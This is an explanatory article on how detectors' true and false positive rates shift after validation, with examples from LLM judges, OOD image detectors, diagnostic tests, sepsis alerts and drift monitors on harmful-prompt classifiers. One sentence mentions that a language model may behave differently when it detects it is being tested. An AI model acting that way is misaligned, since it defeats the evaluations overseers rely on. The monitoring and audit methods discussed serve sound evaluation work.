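Suppose that a team has human labels for Qwen's answers, measures a judge's rates on them and then uses those rates to correct the scores of both models. Fiedler tested this on the other two thirds of the questions. In biology, Gemma 3 was really the better model, with 76.6% of its answers correct against Qwen's 71.8%. The table gives the estimated lead of Gemma 3 in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates:

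| Judge | True lead | Uncorrected | Corrected with Qwen's rates | Corrected with each model's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

The uncorrected scores favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction made the error two to three times as large. The shared correction's intervals exclude zero, so the team would have been confident in the wrong conclusion. Separate rates for each model avoid this, but J was so low for Gemma 3 that the resulting intervals are too wide to be useful.

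Mistral Large, acting as the judge, accepted 70% of Gemma 3's biology answers. When it judged Qwen, it accepted 99% of the correct answers and about 60% of the wrong ones. If those rates also held for Gemma 3, a 70% acceptance rate would mean that most of its answers were wrong, and its corrected accuracy would be 24%. That estimate is wrong because the judge was rejecting correct answers from Gemma 3.

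Even the most stable case, Gemma 4 31B in mathematics, was not stable enough to tell which of two similar models is better. Gemma 3 led by 0.3 points, but with Qwen's rates it appeared to trail by 5.7 (interval 1.0 to 10.6), mainly because of the four-point difference in TPR. Gemma 3's accuracy came out as 69% instead of 74%, an error that might be acceptable in a monitoring system that only has to detect large drops.

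Fiedler simulated the effects of an unstable judge and a weak judge separately. In one series, the judge had a J of 0.3 on model A and between 0.3 and 0.6 on model B, with TPR equal to TNR for each model. The bias of the shared correction grew with the gap in J, and at a gap of 0.3 it was larger than the bias of the raw verdicts. In another series, the gap stayed at 0.05 while the judge's quality varied. The intervals from the shared correction contained the true difference too rarely even when J was moderate, and less often still as J fell.

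Correcting a score with old rates can make it less accurate, even when the judge performs better on the new model. Suppose a judge's true positive and true negative rates are both 0.65 on model A and both 0.80 on model B, so J is 0.3 and 0.6. If model B is right 75% of the time, the judge accepts 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65% of its answers. Correcting this score with A's rates gives (0.65 − 0.35) / 0.30 = 1.00, or 100% accuracy. That is 25 points too high, while the raw score is only 10 points too low.

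#### Changes that J hides

Fiedler recommends measuring J on each model before sharing a calibration, and treating a clear difference as a warning. Finding no clear difference is weaker evidence that sharing is safe, as the results for engineering questions show. Mistral Large rejected 64% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, but accepted slightly more of Gemma 3's correct ones. These differences partly cancelled in J, which differed by 0.10 between the two models, with an interval that included zero. Yet with a shared correction, Gemma 3 appeared to lead by 21 points when its true lead was about one. Comparing the TNRs alone would have given a warning, because the interval for their difference excluded zero.

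The subject of the questions affected the judge's rates as much as the answering model did. With the same prompt, Gemma 4 31B accepted 92% of Qwen's correct answers in mathematics but only 51% in engineering, and it rejected 75% of the wrong answers in mathematics and 92% in engineering. If a deployed chatbot's users moved from mathematics to engineering, the judge's TPR would fall by 41 points with no change to the software. A team that had calibrated the judge on mathematics would see this as a large drop in the chatbot's accuracy.

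A language model may also behave differently in validation than in deployment if it picks up signs that it is being tested, which would change the cases the detector has to judge.

### Medical tests

Medicine has the longest record of rates that changed after validation. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a diagnostic test's measured rates can be falsely high unless the study includes a broad enough range of both sick and healthy people. They also warned of bias if the doctors who establish the true diagnosis know the test result, or if those who interpret the test know the diagnosis. One of their examples was the blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some tumours produce. An early study had found it in 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum, but the early optimism about the test later gave way to disappointment.

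Doctors now call this the spectrum effect. A study that compares very sick patients with very healthy volunteers leaves out the people in between, who are the hardest to classify and the most likely to need the test. A validation set for an OOD detector has the same flaw if its positives come from a very unfamiliar camera and its negatives are all sharp, well-lit images.

The effect can be large even within one clinic. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose positive likelihood ratio, TPR / (1 − TNR), differed with patients' blood pressure. The ratio was 17.0 in patients with a systolic pressure of 100 to 140, close to the 18 of the detector in the running example, and 3.8 in patients with higher pressure. If 10% of each group had the disease, a positive result would be right 65% of the time in the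 first group and 30% of the time in the second.

#### Do the rates change with prevalence?

In *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran the largest check of the textbook view that sensitivity and specificity don't depend on prevalence. They took 6,909 studies of test accuracy from 552 meta-analyses and sorted the studies within each meta-analysis into four groups by prevalence. They left out studies that recruited sick and healthy people separately, because researchers choose the prevalence in such studies.

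As prevalence rose, sensitivity rose and specificity fell. The odds of detecting a true case were 1.47 times as high in the highest-prevalence group as in the lowest, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. If a test has the running example's sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95 where the disease is most common, these ratios would give it a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.98 where the disease is rarest. If the true prevalence there were 10%, someone who still used 0.90 and 0.95 would estimate it as 6.8%.

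In an earlier analysis of 23 meta-analyses, with 416 studies, sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest prevalence within a meta-analysis. For one type of scan for blood clots in the lungs, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and estimated specificity fell from 97% to 58% as prevalence rose from 25% to 82%.

This is consistent with the algebra of label shift, because prevalence needn't be the cause. Places where a disease is common often also have sicker patients. A specialist clinic, for example, sees patients other doctors were already worried about. Murad and colleagues add that a disease is rarely a yes-or-no condition, and that patients close to the cut-off are the most likely to be misclassified.

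A small calculation shows that this is enough to produce the pattern at a fixed threshold. Let the severity of a condition follow a bell curve, and call everyone above a certain severity sick. The test measures severity with a random error half as large as the spread in the population, and flags everyone above the same cut-off:

| Share of people who are sick | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
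| 50% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The test, its threshold and its measurement error are the same in both rows. When the whole population becomes healthier, the people who are still sick tend to be only just sick, and most healthy people are far from the cut-off. The same thing could happen to the polyp detector if images differ from the training data by degrees. A hospital whose cameras all produce images slightly closer to the training data would have fewer OOD images, and the detector would miss a larger share of them.

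It isn't clear how much of the pattern in the real studies comes from this cause. The studies didn't all use the same threshold, and lowering the threshold also raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Murad and colleagues list differing thresholds and imperfect reference tests as possible contributors. Their figures are therefore stronger evidence that published rates differ between settings than that a single test's rates would change by that amount at a fixed threshold.

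### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

One of the most widely used prediction models in American medicine is for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software company Epic includes the model with its electronic health record software. The model computes a risk score from data such as laboratory results and medication, and staff receive an alert when a patient's score exceeds the threshold the hospital has chosen.

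The first version of the Epic sepsis model performed poorly when outside researchers tested it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an evaluation at a large academic centre in which the model had an AUROC of 0.63, triggered alerts on 18% of hospitalisations and missed two thirds of sepsis patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites a sensitivity of 33% for admitted patients at standard alerting thresholds, where 12% of alerts were correct.

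If these figures describe the same evaluation, they determine the rest of the two-by-two table. Correct alerts occurred in 0.18 × 0.12 = 2.2% of hospitalisations, and if that was a third of the sepsis cases, about 6.5% of patients had sepsis. The remaining alerts went to 17% of the patients without sepsis, so TNR was about 0.83 and J about 0.16. With J that low, a fall of one percentage point in TNR would raise the estimated sepsis rate by almost six percentage points, nearly doubling it, so a hospital could not use the alert rate to track how common sepsis was.

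The second version of Epic's sepsis model is better, but its performance also depends on the hospital. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and performance varied widely between institutions. The model raised many alerts, and only a small share of them were correct.

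Different alert thresholds can't explain this range, because AUROC covers all thresholds. If the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves with the same spread, and the threshold is set for a TNR of 0.90, then an AUROC of 0.82 gives a TPR of about 0.51, and an AUROC of 0.92 gives about 0.76. A hospital that relied on another site's TPR could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points. The study advises hospitals to validate the model locally.

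Some apparent changes come from a change in what counts as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (June 2026) evaluated the second version of the sepsis model in two ways at the same threshold. When each hospital stay counted as one case, the AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were correct. When each prediction counted as one case, the AUROC was 0.62 and about 4% of alerts were correct. A hospital that validated the model by stay and then monitored it by prediction would see both figures fall sharply, even though neither the model nor the patients had changed.

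Rates can also change over time within a single institution. *Validation is not enough*, published in July 2026, followed several clinical AI systems at one institution. All had met their validation criteria, but their performance after deployment differed materially from their validation performance, even though their parameters, input features and intended use had not changed. The paper describes a validation result as a snapshot tied to the workflow, documentation and data pipeline of the time. For example, if nurses start recording a measurement earlier in the day, a sepsis model might receive different inputs for the same kind of patient.

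This is the most direct evidence against assuming rates stay constant, because the model and the hospital were both the same throughout. But it covers only overall performance, so we can't tell from it whether TPR or TNR changed more.

### Where the rates held

The rates held in some of these studies. The OOD detectors' TPR held in NICO++ and CCT, and Gemma 4 31B was nearly as good at judging one model's mathematics as the other's. In the analysis of 23 meta-analyses, 15 showed no statistically significant link between prevalence and either rate, though some included as few as ten studies, which may have been too few to detect a link.

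In each of the AI examples, the new cases were about as hard as the old ones, and the detector separated the two classes fairly well. Similar difficulty matters more, but it is hard to check without labels. Gemma 3 and Qwen had similar accuracies in both biology and mathematics, so a team that relied on similar accuracy would have expected the judges' rates to carry over in both subjects.

Good separation helps because it leaves room for the scores to move. Suppose the scores of positives follow a bell curve, and in deployment they all fall by half a standard deviation while the threshold stays the same:

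| TPR in validation | TPR in deployment |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.995 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 |

The same change in the data barely affects the first detector but makes the third miss one in three of the positives it had caught. This may be why the most accurate detectors in the event-tree study often had the most stable rates. But the validation TPR measures the room only for the kinds of positive in the validation set. The robot detector had plenty of room for changed cameras but very little for changed layouts. The medical analysis offers less guidance because the meta-analyses with a significant link did not differ systematically from those without one in type of test, range of prevalence or sample size.

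## Checking and updating the rates during deployment

Once the polyp system is in use, the hospital has the two rates from the validation phase and a growing number of unlabeled images. Some checks on the rates need only the detector's own output and take almost no effort. Planting test cases takes some preparation, and auditing real cases takes experts' time, but the hospital can find out how many real events the detector now misses only through an audit.

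### Checks on flags and scores

The Rogan–Gladen correction also provides the easiest check. An estimate clearly below 0 or above 1, which here means a flag rate clearly below 0.05 or above 0.90, is a sign that at least one of the two rates has changed.

Most harmful changes leave the flag rate well inside the range. With 10% of images OOD, the flag rate is 0.11 if TPR falls to 0.66, and 0.18 if TNR falls to 0.90. When events are rare, a flag rate below 0.05 usually means the detector raises fewer false alarms than before, so this check detects improvements better than failures.

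The hospital can learn more if it stores the scores. If positives and negatives look the same as in validation, the deployment scores are a mixture of the two validation distributions:

deployment scores = r × (scores of positives) + (1 − r) × (scores of negatives)

The Rogan–Gladen correction should then give about the same event rate r at every threshold. Suppose that the scores of each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that a second, higher threshold has a TPR of 0.73 and a TNR of 0.99. The true event rate in each row is 10%:

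| Situation | Estimate at the usual threshold | Estimate at the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 10% | 10% |
| A dirty lens raises the scores of familiar images | 15% | 12% |
| 30% of OOD images now score exactly like familiar ones | 7% | 7% |

In the second row, TNR has fallen to 0.90 and the two estimates differ. In a window of 1,000 images the gap is about two and a half standard errors, so the hospital would probably notice it. In the third row, TPR has fallen to about 0.65, but the estimates match exactly. The scores are the same as in a window where 7% of images are OOD and nothing has changed, so the hospital can't tell the two situations apart by any analysis of the scores.

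### Drift tests

Many monitoring teams use a more general test, which checks only whether recent scores differ from a set of reference scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest difference, across all possible thresholds, between the shares of the two sets that fall below the threshold. It is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap.

Leong tested a KS monitor on four safety classifiers, which detect harmful prompts. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks from public collections. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. To set the alarm level, Leong ran 50 streams without a change, recorded the largest KS statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile of these values.

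All 800 changed streams eventually set off an alarm. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and a paired stream without a change set off no alarm. Both conditions held in 86.8% of runs. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Averages for each combination of classifier and prompts ranged from 24 to 94. Between 2% and 9.5% of unchanged streams set off an alarm, depending on the classifier.

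So the monitor detects changes in traffic well, but a change in traffic doesn't mean that TPR or TNR has changed. Leong's streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the event rate jumped from zero to nearly 100%. This would have set off the alarm even if the classifier's TPR and TNR had stayed constant. In the polyp system, a rise in OOD images from 10% to 50% would raise the flag rate by 34 percentage points. A drift test would easily detect this, although the hospital's estimates of TPR and TNR would still be correct.

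The test can also miss a large fall in TPR. If only the positives change, the share of scores below any given value can change by at most the event rate. With 100 scores in each set, the KS statistic must reach about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level in a single comparison, and a team that repeats the test after every input needs a higher threshold. Even if the detector started missing every OOD image, the expected difference at an event rate of 10% would be only about half of that. At an event rate of 1%, the difference could be at most one percentage point, and each set would need about 37,000 scores for a difference that size to be significant.

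Tests that add up small deviations over time may do better. In a simulation by Leong, the KS monitor detected the change in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of prompts were of the new kind. A cumulative-sum test reached the same detection rate when 4% of prompts were new, although it took about 930 prompts. However, two runs of that test on more varied traffic gave conflicting results, and in one its false alarm rate rose to 100%, so it isn't clear how well it would work in practice.

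Varied traffic also caused problems for the KS monitor. Leong combined harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations, and ran them through one of the classifiers. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the alarm level on the mixed traffic. A team should therefore calibrate a drift test on ordinary live traffic instead of its validation negatives.

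Before running the test, Leong removed every prompt that the classifier scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing prompts. This step matters more for TNR than the drift alarms do, because if the removed creative writing prompts were harmless, the classifier's TNR on creative writing was only 0.38.

### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

Some monitors are designed to raise an alarm only when a shift makes the model less accurate. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe one called D3M, which looks at how much plausible versions of a model disagree:

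1. Train the model so that its last layer represents a range of plausible settings instead of a single one.
2. Take many batches of familiar data. For each batch, sample several versions of the model and record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the model's usual predictions.
3. In deployment, calculate the same figure for each new batch. Raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded values.

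The idea is that the training data make the versions agree on familiar inputs but let them differ elsewhere. On tissue slides from new hospitals, D3M detected the deterioration in 89% of tests with 10 unlabelled slides and in 99% with 50. It was less reliable on heart-disease records, detecting the deterioration in 38% of tests with 10 records and in 69% with 50. It also raised few alarms on later patients in a hospital dataset where the model's accuracy had barely changed, which is an advantage over a plain drift test.

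The proof that disagreement indicates deterioration assumes that the correct answer for any input is the same in training and deployment. The monitor's alarm depends only on the inputs and the model's response to them. If the correct answers change but the distribution of inputs does not, the distribution of every quantity the monitor calculates also stays the same, so the monitor cannot detect the change.

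A detector of harmful requests with the running example's rates receives 10,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It flags 900 of the harmful requests and 450 of the harmless ones. The provider then rewrites its policy, and 500 of the requests it did not flag now count as harmful. TPR falls to 900 / 1,500 = 0.60, but the flag rate is still 0.135, the scores are the same, and any set of models would disagree as often as before.

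The permuted-label experiment in *When to Trust a PFN* shows that a monitor can fail to detect a large drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of ten datasets the monitor's AUROC for telling shifted batches from normal ones stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On the tenth dataset, the monitor detected a difference only because the way the experimenters drew the batches had slightly changed the inputs.

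The same monitor also raises alarms for harmless shifts. On hospital readmission data, accuracy rose by about two points under the shift, yet the monitor raised an alarm at least 92% of the time. The researchers then tried raising an alarm only if the model's confidence had also dropped. Averaged over seven harmless shifts, the share of batches without an alarm rose from 50% to 83%, while the detection rate for harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. The added condition helps as long as the model's confidence reflects its accuracy reasonably well.

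That condition often fails under shift. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, explain that a detector's average confidence tends to overstate its accuracy on shifted data. They also note that unlabelled outputs alone generally don't determine the detector's true performance. Estimating it always requires a further assumption about how the data have changed, and a team can test that assumption only with labels.

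### Planted positives

One way to get labels with little effort is to insert cases whose true status is already known. Airports have done this for decades with threat image projection, in which the X-ray system adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. The security officer presses a button when they suspect a threat, and the system records whether they caught the planted one. Airports typically plant threats in 1% to 4% of bags.

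*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in measured hit rates came from real differences between screeners. This held only when the images were hard enough to keep the average hit rate below 0.9. The hit rates also predicted how screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that planted cases can measure how well screeners detect real threats, even though many of the images look artificial.

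A team can apply the method to an AI detector as follows:

1. Collect confirmed positives, and mark each one so that it can't affect a patient or user.
2. Insert them at random times into live traffic, through the same software as real inputs.
3. Record the share that the detector flags.
4. Remove the planted cases before calculating the flag rate.

The last step is easy to forget, but without it, 20 planted positives in a window of 1,000 real images would add about 18 flags and raise the hospital's estimate from 10% to nearly 12%.

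If the detector flags 90 of 100 planted positives, the 95% interval for its TPR runs from 0.83 to 0.94. This TPR applies only to the kinds of case in the collection. If the planted images come only from cameras A, B and C, the measured TPR will stay near 0.96, however many images from camera D the detector misses. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend a large, representative collection of the items screeners need to detect. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, each collection had about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them every year.

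Unlike human screeners, who may miss a gun today that they would have caught last week, most detectors give the same file the same score every time. Planting the original 200 validation positives would therefore produce 180 flags again unless something in the system had changed. Repeating the test can still catch an unannounced software update, a new image compression setting or a rise in timeouts. To learn how well the detector catches new positives, the team has to keep adding recently confirmed cases or combine old ones with current material, as airports do when they project a stored image of a gun onto today's luggage.

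Planted negatives can measure TNR in the same way. Buser and colleagues note that systems which show pictures of whole bags can also measure false alarms by including some bags without a threat. An AI team has less need for this, since a random sample of its traffic will usually be mostly real negatives.

### Auditing flagged and unflagged cases

To measure the current TPR on real events, somebody has to label a sample of what the detector let through. Suppose that the hospital looks back at its latest 10,000 images, of which the detector flagged 1,350. Clinicians have already reviewed the flagged images, and about 900 were really OOD. The hospital then has specialists check 200 of the 8,650 unflagged images, chosen at random, and they find 5 OOD images:

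- Estimated misses: 8,650 × 5 / 200 = 216
- Estimated TPR: 900 / (900 + 216) = 0.81
- Estimated TNR: (8,650 − 216) / (8,650 − 216 + 450) = 0.95

The TNR estimate is precise, but the TPR estimate isn't. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 5 out of 200 runs from 0.8% to 5.7%, or about 70 to 500 missed images, so TPR could be from 0.65 to 0.93. A detector whose TPR was still 0.90 would produce five or more misses in such an audit about 8% of the time. This result is therefore a reason to label more images, but it doesn't prove that TPR has fallen.

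| Unflagged images audited | Positives found | 95% range for TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 0.65–0.93 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 0.76–0.85 |

If an audit of 200 unflagged images finds no positives, the rule of three still puts the miss rate among all unflagged images below about 1.5%, and TPR above about 0.87.

The hospital might try to save labels by auditing mostly images with scores just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. Suppose 650 of the unflagged images are close to the threshold and 8,000 are far from it, and specialists check 100 of each. They find 25 positives in the first group, which implies about 162 misses, and none in the second. But finding none in 100 is compatible with up to 3% of the second group being positive, or about 240 more misses, so TPR could be 0.85 or below 0.70. Sampling by score works well only if the team also checks plenty of images with scores far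 below the threshold, because a new kind of positive could score that low.

### Why reviewing flags alone cannot give TPR

Many organisations label only the flagged cases, since people have to look at those anyway. From its 1,350 reviewed flags, the hospital knows that 9% of all images were correct flags and 4.5% were false alarms. Several combinations of rates fit these figures:

| If the true event rate is | TPR must be | TNR must be |
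|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.00 | 0.951 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.950 |
| 15% | 0.60 | 0.947 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.944 |

Reviewing flags is therefore a good way to track TNR when events are fairly rare, because nearly all of the traffic is negative whichever row is right. It gives almost no information about TPR.

The opposite mistake is to calculate the rates directly from the available labels. If the hospital pooled its 1,350 reviewed flags with the 200 audited images, it would get a TPR of 900 / 905 = 0.99 and a TNR of 195 / 645 = 0.30, because most of the labelled images are flagged. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. The hospital can avoid it by scaling the audit results up to all 8,650 unflagged images, as in the calculation of 216 misses.

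The problem also arises, less obviously, when users report failures. Clinicians report only the strange images they notice, so those that look normal go unreported. The hospital can use these reports to prove that misses exist, but not to calculate a rate.

### Estimating the event rate from recent labels

If an audit shows that the rates have changed, the simplest response is to replace the old values with new ones estimated from recent labels. The hospital could now use a TPR of 0.81, with its wide interval. It shouldn't average the new figure with the old 0.90 to get a narrower interval unless it has reason to think that both samples contain the same mix of positives.

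If the hospital mainly wants the event rate, it can get more out of the same labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the Rogan–Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, which takes the flag rate in the unlabelled cases and subtracts the detector's average error in the labelled ones:

event rate = flag rate (unlabelled) − [flag rate (labelled) − share of positives (labelled)]

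A tuned version multiplies the two flag rates by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. A weight of one gives the formula above, and with a weight of zero the estimate uses only the count of positives in the labelled sample.

Suppose that specialists label a random 500 of the 10,000 images, flagged or not. They find 56 positives, of which the detector had flagged 45, and the detector had also flagged 22 of the 444 negatives. The flag rate in the other 9,500 images is 0.135. The average error is 0.134 − 0.112 = 0.022, so the estimated event rate is 0.135 − 0.022 = 0.113. Chen and colleagues' variance formulas give the following comparison:

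| Method | Estimated event rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Count positives in the labelled sample | 11.2% | 1.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with rates from the same sample | 11.3% | 1.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 11.3% | 1.2 points |
| Tuned version, with a weight of 0.61 | 11.3% | 1.0 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference always has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large random samples. This is because a random sample contains direct information about the event rate, which Rogan–Gladen discards by using the labels only to estimate TPR and TNR.

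Their result depends on the labelled cases being a random subset of the same traffic. If the hospital used only its reviewed flags, the average error would be 450 / 1,350 = 0.33, and the estimated event rate would be 0.135 − 0.33, or about −20%. Unlike Rogan–Gladen, the method also needs new labels whenever the event rate may have changed. The 500 labels contain only 56 positives, so the TPR is still uncertain, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.89.

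### Several detectors and no labels

A team that runs several detectors can sometimes estimate their rates from the pattern of agreement between them. Statisticians call this a latent-class model because each case's true status is latent, or unobserved. Three detectors can give eight patterns of verdicts, whose shares add up to one, so the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, namely the event rate and each detector's TPR and TNR. If every detector is better than chance, the equations have a single solution.

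Two detectors are enough if the team has data from two sites with different event rates. Each site provides three independent numbers, giving six in total to estimate six unknowns (two event rates and four detector rates). But this again requires the constancy assumption, that each detector has the same TPR and TNR at both sites.

In either case, the detectors also have to be independent once the true status is known. If one detector misses an OOD image, the others must be no more likely to miss it than any other OOD image. This is unlikely to hold when all the detectors learned from the same images. Suppose 10% of images are OOD and all three detectors score 30% of those the same way as in-distribution images. The model will fit the data exactly but give an event rate of 7% and a TPR of 0.90 for each detector, when the true TPR is about 0.65.

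Zang and colleagues describe the same weakness in monitors that compare two radar detectors. If both have the same architecture and training data, they may make the same mistakes under shift, and their agreement will then look like good performance. It is better to give a latent-class model detectors that work in different ways, such as one that reads the camera's settings and one that examines the image. Auditing some cases that none of them flagged is still worthwhile.

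### Reporting a range

When the labels leave TPR uncertain, the hospital can compute a range for each estimate. With a flag rate of 0.135, a TPR between 0.65 and 0.93 and a TNR between 0.945 and 0.955, the event rate, which is the share of images that are OOD, is between 9% and 15%. If the polyp model is right on 90% of familiar images and 50% of OOD images, its overall accuracy is then between 0.84 and 0.86.

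Whether that range is narrow enough depends on the decision. If the hospital requires an accuracy of at least 0.80, the system passes throughout the range, and more labels would be a waste of money. If it requires 0.85, the event rate has to be below 12.5%. With a TNR of 0.95, that is true only if TPR is above:

(0.135 − 0.05) / 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.73

The audit of 200 unflagged images can't show whether TPR is above or below 0.73, because its interval includes values on both sides. The audit of 2,000 gives an interval from 0.76 to 0.85, which is entirely above 0.73. Working out the critical value first helps the hospital choose a sensible audit size.

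### Guarantees under a bounded shift

A team can choose a threshold that allows for a limited shift in the data, instead of measuring the shift. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) do this for robots and aircraft in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*. Their system predicts whether the rest of a run will meet a requirement, such as staying above a minimum height, and uses simulated runs to calculate the safety margin the prediction needs. Because real runs differ from simulated ones, the researchers assume an upper limit on the distance between the distributions of real and simulated runs and enlarge the margin accordingly.

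One measure of distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. With n calibration cases, a tolerated failure rate α and a total variation of at most ε, their method uses the case at rank:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α + ε), rounded up

The polyp detector's developers could use this rule to set their threshold. With 1,000 negatives and a tolerated false alarm rate of 5%, the ordinary conformal rule sets the threshold at the 951st lowest score. If the developers allow for a shift of 0.03 among the negatives, they use the 981st instead. About 2% of negatives like those in validation would exceed it, and the shift can add at most 3 percentage points, so the total stays within 5%. The higher threshold also makes the detector catch fewer events. If the scores follow bell curves with the same spread, TPR falls from 0.90 to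 about 0.81.

The permitted shift must be smaller than the tolerated failure rate, which is a severe restriction. The dirty lens that raised the false positive rate from 5% to 10% moved the scores of familiar images by a total variation of 0.14, so no finite threshold can guarantee a false positive rate of 5% against every shift of that size. A modest increase in the threshold would still have kept the rate at 5% for the dirty lens.

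It is also hard to justify a value for ε. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, a later paper on drone swarms, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the limit is often not known exactly beforehand, and treat it as a setting for making the system more cautious. To estimate it for the polyp detector, the hospital would need labelled negatives from deployment, and with enough of those it could simply set a new threshold. The guarantee is most useful for stating how much shift a given threshold can tolerate, but it doesn't show that the actual shift is smaller than that.

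### When to validate again

Some changes are known in advance, and a team shouldn't wait for a drift test to notice them. How much work they require depends on whether the old labelled cases are still useful:

| Change | What it can affect | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Both rates | Recalculate them from stored scores, on cases that played no part in choosing the threshold |
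| New version of the detector | Both rates | Run it on the stored validation cases |
| New version of the monitored model | The scores, and which cases count as errors | Run the new model and the detector on the stored cases, and label the new outputs |
| Rewritten policy or definition of the event | The true status of old cases | Relabel the stored cases and recalculate both rates |
| New site or equipment | The kinds of positive and negative | Audit flagged and unflagged cases from that site |
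| New user group | The mix of inputs, and often TNR | Audit that group separately |

The first two changes need no new labels, provided that the developers kept the validation inputs, labels and scores. Fiedler's results for LLM judges show why the team should measure the detector's rates on the outputs of a new version of the monitored model, even if that version is more accurate than the old one. New sites and user groups take more work, because the team can't tell from the stored cases what the new inputs look like. Until the local audit is finished, the hospital should report a range for the new site instead of applying the old rates.

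Performance can also change when nothing on this list has happened, as it did for the clinical AI systems in *Validation is not enough*, so a team also needs small random audits at regular intervals. If the hospital checks 200 unflagged images every month, it will have labelled 2,400 after a year, enough to estimate the year's average TPR to within about five percentage points. A large, sudden drop would show up much sooner. At an event rate of 20%, if TPR fell to 0.45, about 13% of unflagged images would be OOD, and one month's sample would contain about 25 of them.
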